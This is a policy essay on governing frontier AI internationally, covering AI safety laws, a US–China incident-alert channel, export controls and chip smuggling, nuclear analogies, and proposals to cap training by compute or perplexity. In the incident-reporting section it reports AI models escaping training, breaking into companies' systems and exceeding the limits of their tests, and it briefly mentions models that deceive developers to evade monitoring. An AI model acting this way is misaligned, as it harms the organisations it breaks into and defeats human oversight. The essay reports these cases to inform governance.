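Certifiers need national rules to audit, and several now exist for frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

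| Law | Duties begin | What large developers must do | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
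| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York has opened registration for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit requirement may prove the most useful American provision for a certifier, because the other two state laws rely heavily on what developers choose to publish. An outside audit would give a foreign government evidence beyond those disclosures.

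Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below California's threshold, so a company might be subject to the duties for large developers but not to those for particular models. The European threshold would cover more of them. California's law requires officials to recommend updates every year, which is more often than most treaties allow.

State laws also can't commit the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. CAISI, the American government's main centre for testing frontier models, has voluntary agreements with the leading companies but no power to stop a release. The security agencies have more authority but weren't designed to evaluate models. In China, at least seven bodies have a stake in the matter, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Both countries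 would probably fail today if a certifier applied ICAO's test, which requires laws, inspectors and the power to act.

### The race to the bottom, and the pull of markets

Strict rules can drive an industry abroad. If each government fears losing its AI companies to a country with laxer rules, all may end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. This has happened in shipping. AI developers can probably move more easily than a port or a steelworks, though their data centres can't.

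A developer that moves abroad to avoid strict rules can still lose sales in countries that require certification. Suppose it earns 100 a year and the rules cost it 5. If those countries buy 40% of its output, moving somewhere uncertified would save it 5 but lose it 40. If they buy only 4%, it would lose 4 and the move would pay. Certification therefore needs a few large markets at the start, and each new member makes staying outside more expensive. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group if a wide agreement proves impossible.

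The earlier condition for deterrence also applies to states. If lax oversight brings a country 10 in extra investment and exclusion from certified markets would cost it 90, others need to notice only one violation in ten. But if the country expects a military advantage worth 1,000, they must notice 92% of violations. The threat of losing market access is therefore much better at deterring countries that seek commercial gains than those in an arms race. China and the United States also have enough domestic customers to do without some foreign ones.

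Companies can also respond to regulation by withholding a model from the market it covers. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next models that handle images as well as text out of the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation. It did not move its headquarters or change the models for everyone else. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some local risks, but not from dangers that cross borders.

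An import ban would also be difficult to apply to AI. Customs officers can check a ship's certificate, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether it was designed with an uncertified model. Online services are easier to block, but anyone can download published weights without going through customs. The ban would work best against large companies that have to disclose their suppliers. These companies also have the most to lose from being caught.

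### An alert line between Washington and Beijing

States can also make rules about conduct and accidents without restricting development. A duty to report accidents requires very little inspection, because the reporting party does the monitoring.

Chinese and US officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because general diplomats staffed them, without the institutions that had technical knowledge or authority over frontier models.

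Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within a week, after the leaders met in Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up the mechanism. They promised another exchange "by November 2026" in the American statement and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications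 between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and on keeping humans in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met on November 19. Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

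The next day, Bessent said more specifically that both sides had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel.

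The November round therefore produced a shared principle, and possibly a military understanding that only one side has described. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue they had promised. According to a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, the next dialogue was still set for November, but a caption is weak evidence. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

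The military principle would be almost impossible to verify. An outside observer who sees a missile strike can't tell whether an officer considered the decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in a second. Neither government has said which operations count as major. The principle might still influence how the two armies write their procedures, especially if commanders already want to stay in charge.

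### Making an alert useful

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, writes in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries would have to agree on what counts as a serious risk or a loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a government that doesn't report them.

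Warning other governments quickly is particularly hard because a company will usually know about an incident first. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the September plan had no role for the private sector. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. California's gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A government that learns of an incident only after 15 days can't give other countries an early warning. Officials in the other country also have to be reachable. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

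Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the mechanism does not require mutual trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. This is plausible for accidents. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, the intrusion could look to China exactly like an attack by American intelligence, and a quick warning might prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same warning. The warning would be more convincing if it came with records that the other side could check, but sharing them would bring back some of the secrecy problems that the channel was supposed to avoid.

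A government may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, or because the incident shows what its models can do. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and the world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of such accidents. That duty is fairly easy to enforce because other countries can detect the radiation from a large accident. But a model that has copied itself to a foreign server may leave no sign that its victim would recognise.

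Aviation encourages reporting by protecting the people who report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI channel could do the same by promising that neither government would use a prompt report as grounds for sanctions. A government could still punish a party that hid an accident, so the promise would strengthen the incentive to report.

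### When the report comes too late

Such a system would cover several incidents from the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts how a large group of OpenAI models escaped from training that July and broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three organisations that month. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. These failures were visible without inspecting the models' training, but the developers and victims noticed them only after the break-ins.

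The laws have the same limit. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of model weights or loss of control only if it results in death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Reporting an accident after it happens is still useful if the same flaw could cause more accidents. Suppose a flaw would cause ten accidents, each doing 20 units of harm. If the first report lets every developer fix the flaw, the total harm falls from 200 units to 20. The report is much less useful if the first accident does 1,000 units of harm, as the release of an engineered disease might, because it comes too late to prevent that harm.

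## Incentives, access and export controls

Countries can lose trade under certification, but a regime can also reward restraint. It can do this because the technology is dual-use, meaning here that it has both civilian and military uses. A state that gives up nuclear weapons, for example, may still want reactors, so others can offer to help build them. But a government that can't buy advanced chips because it might use them for weapons also loses their benefits to its hospitals and companies, and it may come to see the regime as a way to keep its country poor.

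### The nuclear bargain

Countries that give up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and other members promise to share equipment and knowledge with them. The five members that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) doesn't commit anyone to defend a state that disarms. Protection came mostly from separate alliances, such as those the United States had with West Germany and Japan. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, guaranteeing the security of states that complied and threatening those that didn't. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States put its alliance with South Korea in doubt until South Korea dropped plans to buy a French reprocessing plant.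 Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States signed security assurances in 1994. Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice, which makes it harder to persuade other states to rely on such assurances.

Help with peaceful nuclear technology can also contribute to a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Canada couldn't take the reactor back. The United States had more influence over India's power station at Tarapur, which needed regular deliveries of American fuel. A 1978 American law made those deliveries conditional on inspections of all India's nuclear plants. India refused, and in the early 1980s France took over as supplier. A supplier can stop deliveries more easily than it can recover a reactor, but the threat to stop them gives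 it influence only if nobody else will sell.

Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Some of them may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help itself could have had a smaller effect than this pattern suggests.

### A club with compensation

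Emery-Xu and colleagues call their generalised version of this bargain "NPT+". A few great powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading. They agree among themselves on norms for its use, and they compensate everyone else. For AI, the compensation might be access to powerful models through online services.

Such a club is easier to create than a limit on everyone, because it preserves its members' advantages and doesn't require them to open their laboratories to inspection. Suppliers don't need a buyer's consent to refuse a sale, and goods crossing a border are easier to track than work inside a country. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that outsiders have less incentive to cheat, since a tenth nuclear-armed country would upset the world's military balance much less than the first did. This is true of the global balance, but a small country with a dangerous neighbour may still gain a great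 deal from becoming the tenth.

Members can undermine the club too. Their companies want to sell to outsiders, and their governments protect their allies. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite strong evidence of a Pakistani nuclear weapons programme, because Pakistan was helping it oppose the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

### Would a club suit AI?

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the right design for international governance depends partly on whether outsiders can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology or its riskiest inputs. For many uses they can, as when a hospital sends scans to a model in another country and gets back a diagnosis. A ban on chips would do more damage if ordinary industry needed the same ones. At present the most advanced AI chips are specialised, so a country without them can still run most of its economy on ordinary processors,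 though this will become harder as businesses come to depend on AI.

Whether AI will favour destruction over defence probably depends on the field. With enough warning, banks can replace a broken encryption algorithm before thieves learn how to exploit it, but a new disease could spread long before anyone produced a vaccine. The case for restricting access to a technology is strongest where no defence exists and a small group could do the damage. However, a state that is only partly denied computing power may cut corners on safety to keep up.

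Finally, they ask whether the rewards for taking risks will level off. Once each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, it gained little from extra warheads and could agree to limits. Something similar might happen with AI if developers learn to make one class of powerful systems safe and would gain only slightly from building more powerful ones. There is little sign of this yet, as companies keep competing to release a better model every few months.

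Suppose each state with the technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. With 50 such states, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 39%. With five, it is about 5%, but over ten years it also reaches 39%. Limiting the technology to a few states therefore gains time, but it gives lasting safety only if the yearly risk falls.

### How suppliers coordinate

A supplier's refusal to sell has little effect if a competitor makes the sale. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee, CoCom. Any member could veto a sensitive sale, but companies still evaded the rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

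CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to sell. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from this weakening that, paradoxically, controls need more upkeep when the danger seems to recede, because members then have less reason to give up sales.

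Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to block updates to its export control lists, which is hard to square with one paper's description of the arrangement as widely regarded as very successful. In 2024, several members got around Russia's opposition by adopting similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment in their own laws.

Western governments formed the Australia Group in 1985 after learning that Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from ingredients it bought legally from Western companies. Members now control exports of a shared list of chemicals, germs and equipment. If one member has recently refused a sale, others are expected to consult it before approving the same sale, which discourages undercutting. States outside the group complain that it denies them the peaceful trade promised by the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and this dispute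 still divides the biological weapons talks.

### When people can copy the controlled item

These groups mostly control physical goods, so American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s are a closer precedent for AI software. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages, so it made strong encryption hard to export. From 1992 companies could readily get permission to export programs with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American version had 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same attack would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

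US export controls failed to keep encryption software inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which encrypts email, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed the source code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. Lance Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 other countries in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999). The United States dropped most of the limits in 2000.

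The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years. They also left behind weak "export-grade" keys that many websites still accepted in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Export rules cannot retrieve copies of published model weights, just as they could not retrieve copies of the encryption software PGP. Unpublished weights are easier to control than encryption was. A good programmer could write a cipher from a published description, but reproducing a frontier model takes a large computing cluster and a skilled team, and running it also takes chips.

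### American chip controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can also restrict foreign manufacturers, because many depend on American chip-design software. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), as of early December 2026 the United States still allowed Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, but not the newer Blackwell generation.

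Congress may soon tighten controls on chip exports. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text of the annual defence bill, released on December 8, would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and require businesses to track their chips. The bill would also push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said it would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

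The tracking measure grew out of the Chip Security Act. A House committee's version from March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone somewhere forbidden. The method could be a signal from the chip or a "periodic" audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this.

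The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the act, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

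Chips are clearly getting past the existing export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that the company had complied with the law, and *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) summarises his defence as a claim that Nvidia didn't know.

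*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes chip smuggling as large enough to undermine export controls. In March prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited NBC. If all that money bought AI servers at an assumed $40,000 per chip, it would pay for about 62,000 chips, roughly twice the 29,000 in the hypothetical training run above.

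Companies can also use chips without importing them. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this use, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. To detect it, the data centre has to know who its customers are, and the remote-access licences are meant to address this.

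### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export-control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The banned group includes AI that generates malicious code, according to AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), and models trained on what China classes as core data.

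According to an article in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window* (荣 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*), the core technology of a large model would need permission if it met any one of three tests: training with at least 10^26 operations, at least two trillion parameters, or performance among the world's top ten. The ranking test is one answer to the erosion of compute thresholds, since it moves with the frontier automatically. But officials would have to choose a ranking, and the test would cover a model until newer ones pushed it out of the top ten, regardless of how dangerous it was.

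Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, but companies would need permission to sell the underlying technology abroad or install an unpublished restricted model there. The article links the proposal to Manus, an AI company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the sale.

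Technology that is already public would be exempt. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, which ranks in the top ten. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would also protect Chinese companies' advantages, and the two aims are hard to separate in any export control on a dual-use technology. China published the draft while making progress with the United States on AI safety talks, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes, so both governments evidently think they can cooperate while restricting technology exports.

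### What a supplier can take back

Forms of access to AI differ greatly in how much a supplier can withdraw after a violation.

| What the supplier provides | What it can withdraw after a violation | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through an online service | All further use, almost at once | Past answers, and any model it trained on them |
| Rented chips in a data centre abroad | All further computing | Any model it has already trained and copied out |
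| Chips | Future deliveries, repairs and updates | The chips, which can work for years |
| Model weights | Future versions | A working copy, permanently |

Online access to a model is the easiest kind of access to withdraw, and it lets the supplier watch for misuse. Customers can still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. Renting out chips is riskier than selling online access, because the customer can use the chips to build a model that the supplier never sees.

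Physical goods work better as an incentive when they are delivered in stages. Suppose a state would gain 60 from a violation and the sanction is 20. If it has already received chips worth 100, it has no reward left to lose, and by the earlier formula others must catch 75% of violations to deter it. If it has received only the first of five equal shipments, it still has 80 to lose, and catching 38% is enough. The required rate rises with each shipment and returns to 75% when the last one arrives, so the supplier has to keep offering something new.

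Free models reduce what a supplier can threaten to withdraw. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to calculate that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. It is further behind the models that leading companies keep to themselves. A state that loses access to an American service could download Kimi and lose only the difference in value. Suppose frontier AI is worth 100 to the state and the free model provides 90 of that. The state would then lose only 10 if it were cut off, and in the example above others would have to catch 67% of violations instead of 33%.

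The recipient may worry that the supplier will cut it off for reasons other than a violation. Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018 while it was still complying with the nuclear deal, and the American government has already made Anthropic suspend access to a model. A country whose hospitals run on a foreign service might reasonably value that service less than one it controls. The parties could agree in advance on who decides whether a violation has happened. They could also use several suppliers, but then a real violator might find one that keeps selling, as India did with France.

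### Does denial slow a rival or build one?

Supporters of chip controls argue that restricting exports works even when a rival won't negotiate. The restrictions limit how many chips the rival has for training and running its models, and they leave fewer frontier developers to monitor. Reuters credits the American controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but adds that Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The argument holds despite smuggling, because smuggled chips cost more and arrive without the manufacturer's support.

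Critics reply that denying access to a technology gives foreign competitors a market. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict rules for weapons exports. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, later sold satellites without controlled American parts so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia likewise has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. Once China can supply itself, the United States has less to offer in a bargain and is less able to track where the world's chips are.

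China would probably have built its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the export controls. It is unclear how many years the controls have shortened that effort by, and how much this matters depends on when the greatest danger from AI comes. A temporary shortage of chips could be very valuable if the danger comes within a few years, but if it is fifteen years away, the United States may have given up its influence too early.

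Denying chip exports also complicates verification, because smuggling adds to the hidden stock of chips. A government that expected to negotiate a chip registry would have a reason to allow some recorded sales, as long as those chips did not give the buyer the capability the government wanted to limit.

### States outside the club

China's objections to its exclusion are about trade. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reports China's reaction when Congress moved to put the chip measures in the defence bill. China also condemned American sanctions on Chinese AI companies in October, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China's own draft export controls weaken any objection it makes to such controls in principle.

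Friendly states resent a low rank too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over several years, with some exceptions. China and other adversaries remained largely barred from buying them. Poland, a NATO member, was placed in the middle tier and protested, and the European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply, and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The rule was the closest any government had come to an AI version of NPT+, but it offered the middle tier little compensation.

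India has made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons for decades. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, after India's second round of tests. Ten years later the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, although it had kept its weapons and stayed out of the NPT. States that had given up the option of nuclear weapons could fairly question what they had gained by doing so.

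Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that firm guarantees of shared benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race. But many governments want to build AI themselves. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. An AI agreement that offered only online access would give its members less than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, since that treaty lets members own and run reactors under inspection.

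## Limits on development and joint international control

A regime can survive occasional failures of export controls and incident reporting. A smuggled shipment of chips does limited damage, and the parties can tighten the rules afterwards. But when one undetected violation could cause a catastrophe, the earlier calculation supports tighter control of the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss three options. States could cap development and enforce the cap on one another (technology caps), have an international agency enforce it (International Verification), or create a single international developer and forbid everyone else to do the same work (International Monopoly). They think it is too soon to tell whether any of these would suit AI better than a non-proliferation club.

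### Who watches and who acts

| | Cap enforced by states | Cap enforced by an agency | Single international developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must observe | The size of training runs, and any hidden chips | The same | Any large project outside the organisation, and the organisation's own conduct |
| Who observes it | Each state's intelligence services, with whatever access its rivals grant | International inspectors with a standing right of access | Inspectors outside the organisation, a governing board inside it |
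| Time to respond | Until the run ends, often weeks | The same, though inspectors on site could raise the alarm within hours | Longer, if nobody else has a large cluster |
| Who acts on a breach | The other states | The agency may halt a run, but states must punish the violator | Member states against outsiders, the board against its own staff |

A violator could move fast under any cap that leaves the chips in place. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. Other governments often need longer than that to agree on sanctions, so they would have to settle their response in advance.

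An international agency adds more credibility than enforcement power. Its inspectors can report a breach without either rival having to reveal its intelligence sources, but like nuclear inspectors, they depend on governments to respond.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than a cap. Inspectors would not have to measure a national training run or ask what it was for, since any frontier run outside the organisation would be a violation. The advantage is much smaller if companies keep their large data centres to serve customers, because inspectors still have to check that nobody is training models there.

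### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to cap AI development, enforced mainly by states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about losing control of AI. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

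The draft would limit training runs to 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. The upper limit is low, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

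To enforce the limit, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips and track all new ones. Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, wherever they liked. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At the speed given earlier, a 16-chip cluster would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations.

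That safety margin would disappear if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years, 16 chips could then match today's 10^24-operation run in 67 days. At the sixfold rate in Ho and colleagues' later estimate, they could do it in about eight days. Single discoveries can also cause sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold.

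Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research towards superintelligence and research that would undermine the monitoring. Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

The coalition would use export controls to keep chips from countries that refused to join. It would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with unspecified "other means" of disrupting the project. The attacks on Iran show one cost of using force, since inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. The threat of force would be even less credible against the United States or China, because either could respond with nuclear weapons. The main deterrent for each would be the prospect of the other resuming development.

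Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged the political will did not exist. They proposed starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement. They also warned that once an AI system could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane wrote for OpenAI that the company's agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, but that fully autonomous improvement was not happening. Even so, a treaty negotiated now would probably need some of the controls on use that the 2025 draft was meant to avoid.

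### Limits based on predicting text

Leading companies now say they want limits too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who doubt they can safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. The American government has shown less interest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms that technology companies accepted at the White House in September 2026 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

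In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

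Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in large amounts of text. Perplexity measures the uncertainty of these predictions. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

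A limit on perplexity would have a clear advantage over a limit on compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the chips, the model falls below a compute threshold but still reaches the perplexity limit. A perplexity limit also doesn't require anyone to predict which dangerous ability will appear. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but he does not know what they will be.

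Progress on this measure can speed up abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.05 would have taken more than two years at the old rate but takes about four months at the new one. A body that reviewed the limit once a year could easily respond too late to such a change.

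Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published his company's loss curve, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

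Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. He fears a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

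It is uncertain how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared downloadable reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity. Their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If private models behave the same way, a limit would at most halve the pace. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into later training once a limit blocked pretraining.

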